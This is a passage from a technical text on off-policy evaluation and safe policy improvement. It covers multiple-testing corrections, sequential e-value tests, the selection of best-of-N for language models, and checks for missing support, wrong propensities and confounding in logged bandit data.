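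Researchers often evaluate a policy with the model they used to choose it. A search of ten years of the journal *Management Science* found 55 papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two relied on the model for the evaluation, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can produce large estimated gains where there are none, but it does not show that the published gains are false. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), a response from the 2018 study's team, uses real placements to compare the model's predictions with weighted estimates. The table gives the gains in percentage points over an actual employment rate of about 34 per cent, with 95 per cent intervals, for the paper's simplest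 set-up.

| Data | Model alone | Doubly robust | Self-normalised IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| Updated data from 2016 | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

The weighted estimates are not consistently lower than the model's estimates, so they show no sign of an error as large as the one in the simulation. Other set-ups in the paper gave similar or larger gains, and most of those gains were statistically significant. But the intervals in the table are too wide to confirm the size of the gain. They may even understate the uncertainty, because the variance formula assumes that individuals are placed independently, while the agency places whole families.

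The table also shows why engineers have to choose the estimator before the test. In a one-sided test at δ = 0.05, the original policy passes with self-normalised IPS and fails with the doubly robust estimate. On the updated data, the results are reversed. A team that computed both estimates and reported the better one would have claimed success both times.

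## Testing several candidates without losing the guarantee

A search on a few thousand rounds often fails to identify the best candidate. With HCPI's split, for example, the news site picks the near candidate in only 18 per cent of logs. In the rest, it has no good candidate to test. Testing several candidates makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but every extra test is another chance to approve a bad one.

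Suppose the site tests 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as π0. If each test has a 5 per cent error rate and the tests are independent, at least one candidate passes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Deploying a policy as good as π0 does no harm, but slightly worse candidates would pass nearly as often, and deploying any of them would be a mistake. Correlation between the tests lowers the chance of at least one pass, but it is still about 57 per cent when every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5.

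The problem is milder for the news site's far candidates, because they are clearly worse than π0 and rarely pass. The site can't know this in advance, so it needs a method that also works when the candidates are close to π0.

### Dividing the error rate among the candidates

The Bonferroni correction tests each of K candidates at an error rate of δ/K. The chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most K × δ/K = δ. This bound holds whether or not the tests are independent.

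For the news site's 101 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test has an error rate of about 0.0005, and the critical value rises from 1.645 to 3.29. The near candidate's paired standard error is 0.00084. If its estimate equals its true improvement of 0.003, the lower bound is 0.003 − 3.29 × 0.00084, or about 0.00025, so the candidate still narrowly passes.

| Candidates tested | Critical value | Chance that the near candidate passes |
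|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 97% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 84% |
| 101 | 3.29 | 62% |
| 1,001 | 3.89 | 38% |
| 10,001 | 4.42 | 20% |

The critical value grows slowly with the number of candidates. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the near candidate needs about 9,600 rounds when the site tests one candidate and about 26,600, less than three times as many, when it tests 101.

These figures use the t bound, and a high critical value relies on the far tail of the normal distribution, where the approximation is least accurate. The correction also doesn't help when the log lacks a rare action on which π0 depends. In the earlier example, the standard error was zero, so the worse policy would pass at any critical value. With logarithmic smoothing, correcting for 101 candidates makes the near candidate fail, just as correcting for 100 values of λ did. It would need about 24,000 rounds for its lower bound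 to be positive on average.

### Using the correlation between candidates

Bonferroni is too strict when candidates resemble each other, because similar policies tend to be overestimated in the same logs. Simultaneous bounds can account for this by using one critical value, found by simulation, for all candidates.

1. Compute the paired terms (w − 1)r for every candidate, and estimate their covariance matrix.
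2. Draw many vectors of normal errors with mean zero and this covariance matrix.
3. Divide each error by its candidate's standard deviation, and record the largest result in each vector.
4. Use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the critical value for every candidate.

In about 95 per cent of logs, no candidate's estimate exceeds its true improvement by more than the critical value times its standard error, so all the lower bounds hold at once. If the news site's 101 candidates were uncorrelated, the critical value would be almost the same as Bonferroni's. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would fall to about 3.05, and the near candidate would pass in 70 per cent of logs. At a correlation of 0.9, it would fall to 2.37, and the near candidate would pass in 89 per cent.

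### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing tests each candidate at the full error rate δ instead of dividing δ among them. Engineers put the candidates in order before they look at the test data, then test them in that order until one fails.

The proof is based on the first candidate in the sequence that does not improve on π0. The procedure can make a mistake only if it reaches this candidate and the candidate passes, which happens with probability at most δ no matter how many bad candidates come later.

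The power of this method depends heavily on the order in which the site tests the candidates. If the near candidate comes first, it passes in 97 per cent of logs, the same rate as if the site had tested only that candidate. If even one far candidate comes before it, the procedure almost always stops before reaching the near one.

The site could order its candidates by their average (w − 1)² on the training rounds, from lowest to highest. This ordering uses no rewards and starts with the policies closest to π0, for which the tests are most precise. The near candidate would then be first. The order would suit a site whose large changes are rarely improvements, but it could miss a policy that is far from π0 and much better if a closer policy that is slightly worse than π0 comes before it.

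### Learn-then-test

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, place these corrections in a general framework called learn-then-test. They start from a finite list of settings, which any search method may have produced beforehand. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its risk, meaning its average loss, exceeds a limit chosen by the user. The settings for which they reject this hypothesis form a certified set. If the procedure keeps the chance of even one wrong rejection at or below δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every setting in the set meets the limit.

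For safe policy improvement, the hypothesis for candidate k becomes

Hₖ: V(πₖ) ≤ V(π0)

and the paired terms supply the evidence against it.

The framework expresses the evidence as a p-value, a number that falls below any level u with probability at most u when the hypothesis is true. In their setting, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple p-value. With importance weights, the width b of the interval that contains the terms takes the place of 1, and for a positive estimate D the p-value is

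p = exp(−2nD²/b²)

For the near candidate, with b = 3 and D = 0.003, this is 0.96, which is no evidence. A p-value based on the normal approximation is about 0.00017, or 0.017 after multiplying by 101 for the Bonferroni correction, so the candidate passes at δ = 0.05. The framework accepts any valid p-value, but with bandit data its usefulness depends on which one is chosen.

Engineers can choose from the certified set however they like, even by looking at the same data again, because every choice is safe if the set contains no bad policy. The site might deploy the policy with the highest estimated value, the one that is cheapest to run or the one that is easiest to explain.

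This freedom depends on controlling the chance of any wrong rejection. Farzaneh and Simeone also cover procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong rejections in the set. These procedures certify more candidates, but a set of twenty may then contain a bad one, and picking the candidate with the highest score may well select it. The weaker criterion is better suited to drawing up a shortlist for further tests than to choosing a policy for immediate deployment.

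### When the search used the same data

All of these corrections require that the candidates not depend on the rounds used to test them. Adaptive search methods such as the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) violate this condition if they use scores from those rounds to propose the next setting. An engineer who runs 101 trials this way and divides δ by 101 has no guarantee.

A constructed example shows how badly this can fail. The site's visits are divided into 100 equal segments. Each of the first 100 trials changes the headline in one segment, and each change is harmful by a tenth of the standard error of its estimate. The search then combines all the changes with positive estimates into one policy, which becomes trial 101. On average, this policy contains 46 changes, and its estimated improvement is about 5.2 standard errors above zero. It passes the corrected test in more than 99%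 of logs, although it is always worse than π0.

The correction fails because it covers only the policies that the search tried, not those it would have tried on a different log. Trial 101 could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Correcting for all of them requires a critical value of about 11.7, which the combined policy would almost never reach. TPE is less greedy than this, but it also moves towards settings that scored well by chance.

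Engineers have three valid options. The simplest is to fix the list of candidates before scoring anything, as in a grid search or a random search that draws all its settings in advance. The second is to let the search adapt freely and test its results on fresh rounds. The third is to correct for every setting the search could have proposed.

The last option, correcting for the whole grid, often raises the critical value only modestly. If a search tries 200 settings from a grid of 3,000, the critical value is 4.15 for the whole grid, compared with 3.48 for the 200 trials. Each grid point must stand for one definite policy, so engineers also need to fix the training data and the random seeds. With continuous hyperparameters there is no finite number to divide by, so the correction needs a bound on the complexity of the whole policy class. Such bounds tend to be very loose for click rates.

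### Testing a shortlist on fresh data

Testing every candidate reduces statistical power, while testing only one relies on a search that may pick the wrong candidate. CSPI-MT, by Cho and colleagues, tests a shortlist instead. It is designed for threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as predicted benefit, is above a cutoff. The method uses 20 per cent of the data to choose the cutoffs and the other 80 per cent to test them jointly.

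The shortlist starts with the cutoff that is most likely to pass. The method then tries cutoffs with larger estimated gains, beginning with those whose estimates are most correlated with the first cutoff's. It adds a cutoff only if all the lower bounds predicted for the test stay positive under the higher critical value that the longer list requires. Neighbouring cutoffs assign treatment to almost the same people, so adding one raises the critical value only a little. This procedure takes time linear in the number of cutoffs, whereas checking every possible shortlist would take exponential time.

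The joint test uses simulated critical values like those described above. If several cutoffs pass, the method deploys the one with the largest estimated gain on all the data, including the search data. Reusing the search data here is safe because the joint guarantee covers every cutoff that passes, however the method chooses among them.

The paper's formula for the joint lower bound contains a sign error. It defines the critical value as a low quantile of the smallest simulated error, which is a negative number, and then subtracts it, so the bound is above the estimate. With a single candidate exactly as good as π0, the formula as printed would approve a change in 95 per cent of logs instead of 5. The correct formula uses the absolute value of the critical value and multiplies it by the standard deviation, where the paper prints the inverse of the standard deviation.

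At a permitted error of 5 per cent, CSPI-MT's pass rates exceeded HCPI's by about as much as those of the version that tests one cutoff. Testing several cutoffs helped most on a problem where the treatment benefited people with the highest scores, harmed those with the lowest and had no effect on most people. At the strictest error level, 1 per cent, the average gain from both versions was at least four times HCPI's.

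The most important safety check used a treatment that harmed everyone slightly and a baseline of treating nobody. No cutoff could improve on the baseline, so every change was a mistake. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain led to a mistake in more than 80 per cent of runs. HCPI and both versions of the new method kept mistakes below the permitted rate at every level tested. The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text but 2,000 in a figure caption. The guarantee holds only for large samples, so 2,000 would be the stronger test.

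The news site can use the same idea with a plain Bonferroni correction. The table is based on the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of splits, where the search ranks candidates by a lower bound on the improvement.

| Search rounds | Test rounds | Candidates tested | Site deploys the near candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 12,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 5 | 52% |
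| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 54% |
| none | 20,000 | 101 | 62% |

Submitting five candidates instead of one triples the success rate of HCPI's split, because the near candidate is among the top five in 64 per cent of logs. It also makes the size of the split matter much less. Testing all 101 candidates on all the rounds does best here, but only because the site trained them on other data and fixed the list. With 10,001 candidates, the near candidate would pass in only 20 per cent of logs, and a shortlist would probably do better.

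### Choosing how many responses a language model draws

Some hyperparameters take effect only when a system is in use. In best-of-N sampling, a language model draws N responses to a prompt, and a separate scoring model picks the one with the highest score. Setting N = 1 gives the original model, which serves as π0. A larger N gives the scoring model more influence. If its scores imperfectly reflect what users want, the true reward can rise at first and then fall as N grows, while the scores keep rising.

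Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, choose N from a log that contains one response and one reward per prompt. Importance weighting seems to need the probability that the model would write each response, which many commercial models don't reveal. The method gets round this by using the rank of the response. Let F be the probability that the logged response scores higher than a fresh one. If ties are negligible, its weight is

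w = N · F^(N−1)

With N = 4, a response that beats 90 per cent of the alternatives has a weight of 2.9, and a median response has a weight of 0.5. Engineers can estimate the weight by drawing extra responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower. The same extra responses can be used for every value of N, and the estimate is unbiased as long as there are at least N − 1 of them.

The paper combines these weights with a reward model in a doubly robust estimator. Subtracting the terms for N = 1 from those for each larger N gives a paired estimate of the improvement. The Safe Improvement rule then computes simultaneous lower bounds with a multiplier bootstrap.

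1. For each N, subtract the average improvement from every prompt's term.
2. Draw one random number per prompt from a standard normal distribution, and multiply that prompt's terms for all N by it.
3. Sum the results for each N, divide by the square root of the number of prompts and by the standard deviation of the terms for that N, and record the largest value.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the 95th percentile as the critical value.

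Using the same random number for every N preserves the correlation between the estimates. With normal multipliers, the simulated errors have exactly the covariance estimated from the data, so this is another way to run the CSPI-MT simulation. It avoids storing a covariance matrix, which helps when there are many candidates.

The rule picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. For a fixed list of N values, Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing a policy worse than N = 1 is at most 5 per cent in the limit of a large log. They also prove that the chosen policy's value approaches the best achievable with any N on the list. The theorem requires the scoring and reward models to be trained on separate data.

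They tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with three language models and two scoring models. The candidates were N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. In each of 100 repetitions, they used 3,973 prompts with one graded response each, then measured the accuracy of the chosen N on 1,319 separate questions. The hardest case for safety was Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST scoring model, because N = 1 was already the best choice.

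| Rule | Average change in accuracy, percentage points | Runs with a worse result than N = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always N = 256 | −1.50 | 100% |
| Highest IPS estimate | −0.84 | 77% |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | −0.82 | 73% |
| Safe Improvement with IPS | 0.00 | 1% |
| Safe Improvement with doubly robust | −0.19 | 14% |

The lower bounds prevented most of the harm, but 14 per cent is too far above the permitted 5 to be chance in 100 runs. With Llama-3.2-3B and the same scoring model, the doubly robust version did harm in 12 per cent of runs. The correction for several candidates did not cause the excess, because even the ordinary 95 per cent interval for a single doubly robust estimate contained the true value only 85 per cent of the time on the Qwen problem at N = 256.

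This probably has the same cause as the doubly robust estimator's earlier difficulty with rare, heavily weighted failures. At a large N, nearly all the weight falls on a few responses with very high scores, and the log may contain too few wrong answers among them. When Schweisthal and colleagues extended the list to N = 512, the harm rate on the Qwen problem rose from 14 to 33 per cent. The correction could not make up for adding one more candidate with an unreliable bound, so engineers should exclude such candidates before looking at any rewards.

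The IPS version was much safer, but it improved accuracy less when improvement was possible. With the better scoring model, Skywork, a larger N improved Qwen's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. Safe Improvement gained 2.2 points with the doubly robust estimator and 0.4 with IPS.

### Adding noise to the selection instead of splitting the log

*SNPL*, by Cho and colleagues, selects and tests policies on the same data. It relies on algorithmic stability, an idea from research on privacy. A random selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing any single record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A stable selection can't depend much on the accidents of one log, so a modest correction is enough to make later tests valid. With n records and a permitted error α, the tests must use the stricter level

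α′ = (α − δ) exp( −nε²/2 − ε √( n ln(2/δ)/2 ) )

Here δ is any number between 0 and α, and engineers pick the value that makes α′ largest. The paper's experiments use α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1/√n, which makes α′ about 0.081.

To make the selection stable, the method adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and compares the result with a noisy threshold. It goes through the list until it has kept about ten policies, then computes simultaneous bounds at level α′ for only those policies, whereas a Bonferroni correction would have to cover the whole list. It deploys the best of the kept policies that meets every requirement.

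The main experiment used a technology company's data on the text-message problem that motivated the paper. There were 2,949 candidate policies, and a new policy could raise delivery costs by at most half. With 12,000 records and finite-sample bounds, SNPL deployed a new policy in 99.3 per cent of runs, while data splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34 per cent. SNPL never deployed a policy that broke a requirement.

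The selection step seems to have contributed almost nothing to these results. By the paper's formulas, the noise added to each lower bound in this experiment has a scale of at least 3,200/√n, where n is the number of records. With 12,000 records that is 29, while no outcome can exceed 1. The standard error of an estimated improvement also shrinks like 1/√n, so the noise is more than a thousand times larger at any sample size. Reducing the noise scale to 0.1 would take about a billion records. The method therefore keeps ten more or less arbitrary policies from the early part of the list and tests those.

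That works well if most of the policies are good. They probably were here, because the company had used the rest of its 1.2 million records to build a list of policies with favourable trade-offs between retention and cost. In a synthetic experiment with lists of 500, 1,000 and 2,500 policies, SNPL deployed a new policy in 19 to 23 per cent of runs, compared with 54 to 63 per cent for Bonferroni. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger signal in the synthetic data, which helps the methods that consider every policy.

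If the news site tested ten arbitrary candidates, they would include the near one about one time in ten, and the site would deploy it in roughly 8 per cent of logs. An engineer with a list like the company's can get the same benefit without adding noise by naming ten promising policies before looking at the test data and dividing the error rate by ten.

### Logs that keep growing

A site that collects new rounds every day will want to check the results every day. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because each look is another chance for a bad policy to pass. E-values provide a way to keep looking. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. For clicks and a fixed λ between 0 and 1, a suitable e-value after t rounds is the product

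Eₜ = (1 + λ(w₁ − 1)r₁) × … × (1 + λ(wₜ − 1)rₜ)

As in the proof for logarithmic smoothing, the product averages at most 1 if the candidate is no better than π0. It resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes a share λ on the candidate in every round. By Ville's inequality, the product for such a candidate has at most probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the site can check after every round and deploy the candidate once the product reaches 20. The Bonferroni correction for 101 candidates raises this threshold to 2,020.

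For the near candidate, the best λ is the improvement divided by the variance, about 0.21. The product then typically reaches 20 after about 9,300 rounds and 2,020 after about 24,000. The Bonferroni-corrected t-test has a 50 per cent chance of success at about 17,000 rounds, so being able to check at any time, with a guarantee for a log of any size, needs about 40 per cent more data. It is better to set λ too low than too high, because the logarithm of the product still grows at three quarters of its best rate when λ is half the best value, but hardly grows at all when λ is twice that value.

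Farzaneh and Simeone describe a sequential version of learn-then-test that uses running e-values in this way. It usually evaluates the most promising settings next and occasionally tries others, which reduces the number of evaluations when each one takes time or money. With logged bandit data, each round provides evidence about every candidate at once, so most of the saving comes from stopping early.

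*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) instead gives a method for finding the best policy in a list as the log grows. The method computes a confidence interval for each policy that stays valid at all times, dividing the error rate δ equally among the policies. It drops a policy when that policy's upper limit falls below another's lower limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops the best policy. The logging policy may change over time, as long as it depends only on past data and its probabilities are known.

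The method's advantage is that it stops early when the best policy is easy to identify. In simulations, Molitor compared it with a study whose size was set in advance for an assumed gap between the best two policies. Stopping early saved about 20 per cent of the data when the true gap was 25 per cent larger than assumed, and 60 to 80 per cent when it was two to three times larger. Molitor also reanalysed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that compared eight policies for reducing the spread of misinformation. The method dropped two policies after about 1,000 users, two more by 11,000, and the control policy, which did nothing, at about 13,000. It could not distinguish between the remaining three.

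The best policy on a list may still be worse than π0, so π0 has to be on the list too. As long as π0 hasn't been eliminated, the other remaining policies may be worse than it. Farzaneh and Simeone similarly note that testing whether a setting is the best can show which settings to discard, but not how risky the remaining ones are. The site can safely switch to a policy once its lower limit exceeds π0's upper limit. If two policies tie for best, the list will probably never shrink to one. Wei (2026) shows in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* that ties can also invalidate standard confidence intervals for the best value.

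Separate intervals also lose the advantage of pairing. With separate intervals for the news site's 101 candidates and π0, the near candidate's lower limit would not pass π0's upper limit until the log had at least 750,000 rounds, about thirty times as many as the paired e-value needs. Engineers who only want to improve on π0 should therefore track paired e-values and search for the best policy later.

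Molitor's guarantee assumes that each policy's value stays constant while the log grows. In many systems the value changes, because people tire of an intervention or respond to it only while it is new. A headline that outperforms the old one in its first hours may be worse by the time the evidence is strong enough to deploy it.

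## Checking whether the log can support the decision

All the tests so far assume that π0 tried the actions the candidate favours, that the recorded propensities are correct, that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the reward, and that readers will behave the same way after deployment as before. If any of these assumptions is false, a bad policy can pass the tests, and a longer log often makes this more likely.

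### Actions missing from the log

If π0 never takes an action, IPS counts that action's reward as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the resulting bias is the negative of the expected reward the candidate would earn from such actions. IPS therefore underestimates the candidate's value if rewards are scaled to be positive and overestimates it if they are scaled to be negative.

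Suppose every headline has a click rate of 0.05, and a candidate policy shows a new headline 40 per cent of the time, though π0 never shows it. If a click scores 1 and a missed click scores 0, the candidate's IPS estimate averages 0.03, so it looks much worse than π0 even though the two are equally good. If a click scores 0 and a missed click scores −1, π0 has a value of −0.95 and the candidate's estimate averages −0.57, so the candidate looks much better. Self-normalised IPS gives the right answer on both scales, but only because the new headline is as good as the others. The doubly robust estimator uses the reward model's prediction for the new headline, and the log has no data on that headline to correct the prediction.

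Even with an unlimited log, the policy with the highest IPS estimate can be worse than the best policy. Sachdeva and Joachims prove that, for some reward distributions, the gap is at least the range of the rewards times the largest total probability that any policy puts on unlogged actions.

Engineers usually check four quantities: the average weight, the largest weight, the share of the candidate's probability on actions that π0 never takes, and the effective sample size,

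ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of unweighted rounds that would give an equally precise estimate. The table gives all four for the two-context example, in which π0 shows headlines A and B equally often on phones and shows B in only 1 per cent of desktop visits. The log has 20,000 rounds, and every candidate shows A on phones.

| What the candidate does on desktops | Average weight | Effective sample size | Largest weight | Share on actions π0 never takes |
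|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows π0 | 1.00 | 13,333 | 2 | 0% |
| Always shows B | 1.00 | 392 | 100 | 0% |
| Always shows a new headline, C | 0.50 | 5,000 | 2 | 50% |
| Shows D in 1% of visits and otherwise follows π0 | 0.995 | 13,288 | 2 | 0% |

The second and third candidates each fail at least one check. The last candidate passes them all, but π0 shows headline D only once in a million desktop visits, so the log has a 99 per cent chance of not containing D. If D appears once, its weight is 10,000 and the effective sample size drops from 13,288 to 9.

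Until D appears in the log, the average weight is only one standard error below 1, because the candidate rarely shows D. The effective sample size and the largest weight describe only the rounds in the log. The candidate's share on actions that π0 never shows is zero, because π0 does show D, though very rarely. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves a similar result about waiting until the estimated variance is small. With high probability, engineers who do this will stop at a sample size that depends on their tolerance, not on the distributions they are comparing.

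If engineers have the full logging policy, they can avoid this by summing π(a|x)²/π0(a|x) over all actions in each logged context. The average of these sums is the expected value of w², and dividing 20,000 by it gives 388 for the last candidate. The same probabilities also give the largest possible weight. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), for example, the trial's design limits every weight to 2.375, so no larger one can be missing from the sample.

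None of these checks covers actions that π0 takes and the candidate drops. In the earlier example, the 50-round log lacks the rare action that π0 depends on, and the candidate's effective sample size is 50 even though the candidate is worse than π0. Engineers should therefore also list the actions that the candidate drops and calculate each one's expected count in the log. An action with an expected count of 3 is absent from about 5 per cent of logs.

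Clipping makes the effective sample size look better without adding information. If the site caps the weights of the candidate that always shows B on desktops at 2, its effective sample size rises from 392 to 5,100. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, met this problem when they compared language models on 4,961 prompts. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1 per cent of the log to over 80 per cent, but the estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47 per cent of the time. They explain this with a lower limit on the standard error of IPS. For any set of context-action pairs, the standard error is at least

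σ α / √(βn)

where α is the candidate's probability of landing in the set, β is the logging policy's, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the reward within it. For headline B on desktops, α is 0.5, β is 0.005 and σ is 0.222, so the limit is 0.0111. The actual standard error of the candidate's value is 0.0115, which means that these rare rounds cause nearly all the noise.

A common threshold for the effective sample size is 10 per cent of the log, but no fixed threshold works everywhere. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested the check on simulated logs for policies that treat a fixed fraction of people. The check distinguished risky logs from safe ones fairly well, but the best threshold changed with the size of the log. Within a single log, it was a poor guide to which candidate's estimate to trust, and a higher effective sample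 size went with a smaller error in only 58 per cent of 450 logs. The estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high, but a low value is a good reason to distrust the standard error.

When support is missing, the safest response is to follow π0 in the affected contexts. Sachdeva and Joachims consider three other responses: forbidding unlogged actions, predicting their rewards with a model, and limiting how much probability a policy may put on them. Forbidding them requires the system to compute π0's probabilities at every visit, which takes a lot of computation after several generations of policies. Sachdeva and Joachims recommend limiting the probability as effective and easy to use. This reduces the error but does not remove it.

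### Wrong propensities

Suppose π0 shows headline C in 10 per cent of visits, but the log records a propensity of 0.05. This can happen if a filter removes some of the other headlines after the system has recorded its probabilities. Each click on C then counts twice as much as it should. If C's click rate is 0.045, a candidate that always shows it gets an average IPS estimate of 0.09. The candidate seems to improve on π0's click rate of 0.05 by 0.04 but is actually worse by 0.005. A recorded propensity of 0.20 would instead halve the estimate, which can hide a good policy.

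A longer log shrinks the standard error but not the bias. This bad candidate passes the paired t-test about 40 per cent of the time with 2,000 rounds and more than 99 per cent of the time with 20,000.

Two simple checks reveal the mistake. The average weight is 2 instead of 1, and C appears about 2,000 times in 20,000 rounds instead of the 1,000 implied by the recorded propensities, a difference of more than 30 standard errors. Engineers should compare the counts separately for different kinds of context, because errors can cancel in the total. For example, if the log records 0.10 everywhere but the true propensity is 0.05 on phones and 0.15 on desktops, and both are equally common, the overall count looks right. The lasting solution is to record the probabilities after the last filter has run.

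If nobody recorded the propensities, engineers have to estimate them, and this can do more damage than poor overlap. In Li's benchmark, IPS was off by more than 10 per cent in 6.3 per cent of the test settings when it used the true propensities. With estimated propensities, that share rose to between 37 and 63 per cent, depending on the model. The doubly robust estimator was almost unaffected, because its reward model compensated for the errors. Li notes that the simulated logging policies were unusually hard to estimate, so these figures describe a difficult case.

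When propensities are estimated, a higher effective sample size can accompany a larger error instead of a smaller one. The crudest model in the benchmark gave everyone the same propensity of treatment, so the effective sample size mostly measured how often the logged action matched the candidate's. This was highest where the true propensities were most extreme. The median error of IPS was about 0.035 in the settings with the lowest effective sample sizes and 0.349 in those with the highest.

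### Information that the log does not contain

Even propensities that match the log perfectly can lead to a wrong estimate if whoever chose the actions knew something that the log omits. Suppose an editor chooses between headlines A and B and tends to use B on busy news days, when readers click more on everything. If the log doesn't record how busy each day was, the estimate will overstate how many clicks B would get if it were used every day.

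| Kind of day | Share of visits | Editor shows B | Click rate of A | Click rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 50% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Quiet | 50% | 20% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Headline B is worse than A on both kinds of day, and always showing it would give a click rate of 0.045, compared with 0.050 for the editor's choices. But 80 per cent of the rounds with B come from busy days, when readers click more, so B's click rate in the log is 0.06, while A's is 0.04. The editor shows each headline half of the time overall, so engineers estimate a propensity of 0.5 for each headline and a click rate of 0.06 for always showing B. With 20,000 rounds, the apparent improvement is more than six standard errors above zero.

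The weights pass every check here. The average weight is 1, the largest is 2 and the effective sample size is 10,000. A reward model fitted to the log also predicts 0.06 for B, so the doubly robust estimator does not help either.

Disagreement between estimators can be a warning sign. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of treatment choices in a stroke registry, allows a difference of at most 0.02 between a doubly robust estimate and a model-based one. The difference was 0.055 with the original reward and 0.007 after an adjustment for confounding. But in the headline example, all the estimators give the same wrong answer. The log alone cannot rule out hidden confounding, so engineers need to know how π0 made its choices. The choices are safe to use if they depended only on the recorded context and a random number.

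### Readers who change and logging policies that learn

The same arithmetic can mislead when conditions change over time. Suppose the quiet days are the first week of the log and the busy days are the second, and π0 raises B's share from 20 to 80 per cent between them. If engineers use the average propensity of 0.5, they will overestimate B's value. Here they can get the correct value of 0.045 by using each round's own propensity.

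Correct propensities do not account for changes in the improvement over time. Estimating the improvement separately for each week can show only large changes. With 5,000 rounds a week, the difference between two weekly estimates for the near candidate has a standard error of 0.0024, so a reversal from +0.003 to −0.003 would usually be visible, but a fall from +0.003 to +0.0015 usually would not. Testing on the most recent rounds instead of a random sample at least brings the test closer to the conditions the policy will face.

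Average rewards in a learning algorithm's log can also be biased, because its propensities depend on earlier rewards. Suppose an algorithm shows a new headline to one reader, and to a second only if the first one clicks. If the true click rate is 0.5, the click rate in the log is 0 half of the time and averages 0.75 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.375. The low click rates stay low because the algorithm stops collecting data on headlines that start badly. IPS removes this bias if the algorithm always leaves some chance of showing the headline and records the correct propensities.

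Ordinary confidence intervals can still fail. If a headline starts badly, the algorithm rarely shows it again, so later clicks on it have large weights and the estimate is noisy. If it starts well, the estimate is precise. Because the noise depends on early luck, the estimate divided by its standard error may not be close to normally distributed, even in a long log.

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, October 2026) corrects for this by reweighting the rounds. Its method estimates how much the best policy in a given class improves on a fixed baseline q.

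1. Find the policy πₜ that does best on the earlier rounds, giving less weight to later ones because their IPS terms are noisier.
2. Compute the paired term Dₜ = (πₜ(a|x) − q(a|x)) r / pₜ, where pₜ is the propensity in that round.
3. Use the earlier rounds to predict the standard deviation of this term, σ̂ₜ.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the paired terms:

Σₜ (Dₜ/σ̂ₜ) / Σₜ (1/σ̂ₜ)

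Dividing by σ̂ₜ gives every term about the same variance, whatever the algorithm has done so far. A central limit theorem for dependent data then applies, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 √n / Σₜ(1/σ̂ₜ) on either side of the estimate. Step 1 uses only earlier rounds, so no policy is scored on the data used to select it. The method also works when several policies tie for best. Engineers can save computation by refitting the policy at widely spaced times instead of at every round.

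The method requires known propensities and readers whose behaviour does not change. The smallest propensity can fall over time, but no faster than about t^(−α) for some α below 1. Many learning algorithms break this rule unless engineers add a minimum amount of random exploration.

In simulations with 2,000 to 15,000 rounds, the intervals contained the true improvement about 95 per cent of the time for α up to 0.25. At α = 0.5, this coverage was only 77 to 82 per cent. This is a serious limitation, because an algorithm that learns at the best possible worst-case rate needs an α of at least 0.5. Choosing and evaluating a policy on the same data gave coverage of only 51 to 66 per cent.

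If the lower end of a valid interval is positive, some policy in the class is probably better than the baseline, but the one the site wants to deploy may not be. To test the safety of a fixed candidate, engineers can use the running e-values described earlier. These remain valid when the propensities depend on past rewards, as long as the stake λ is small enough to keep every factor positive.

### Why no selection rule can match an oracle

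Even with correct propensities and stable readers, a log may not contain enough information to choose the best hyperparameters. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) proves this for contextual bandits with linear reward models. The paper considers a fixed log of n rounds and M nested model classes, each containing all the features of the previous one. For each class, a base algorithm fits the rewards by ridge regression and chooses the action whose predicted reward, minus a penalty for uncertainty, is highest.

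With high probability, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the policy from class k falls short of any comparison policy π by at most

εₖ + √(dₖ/n) · Cₖ(π)

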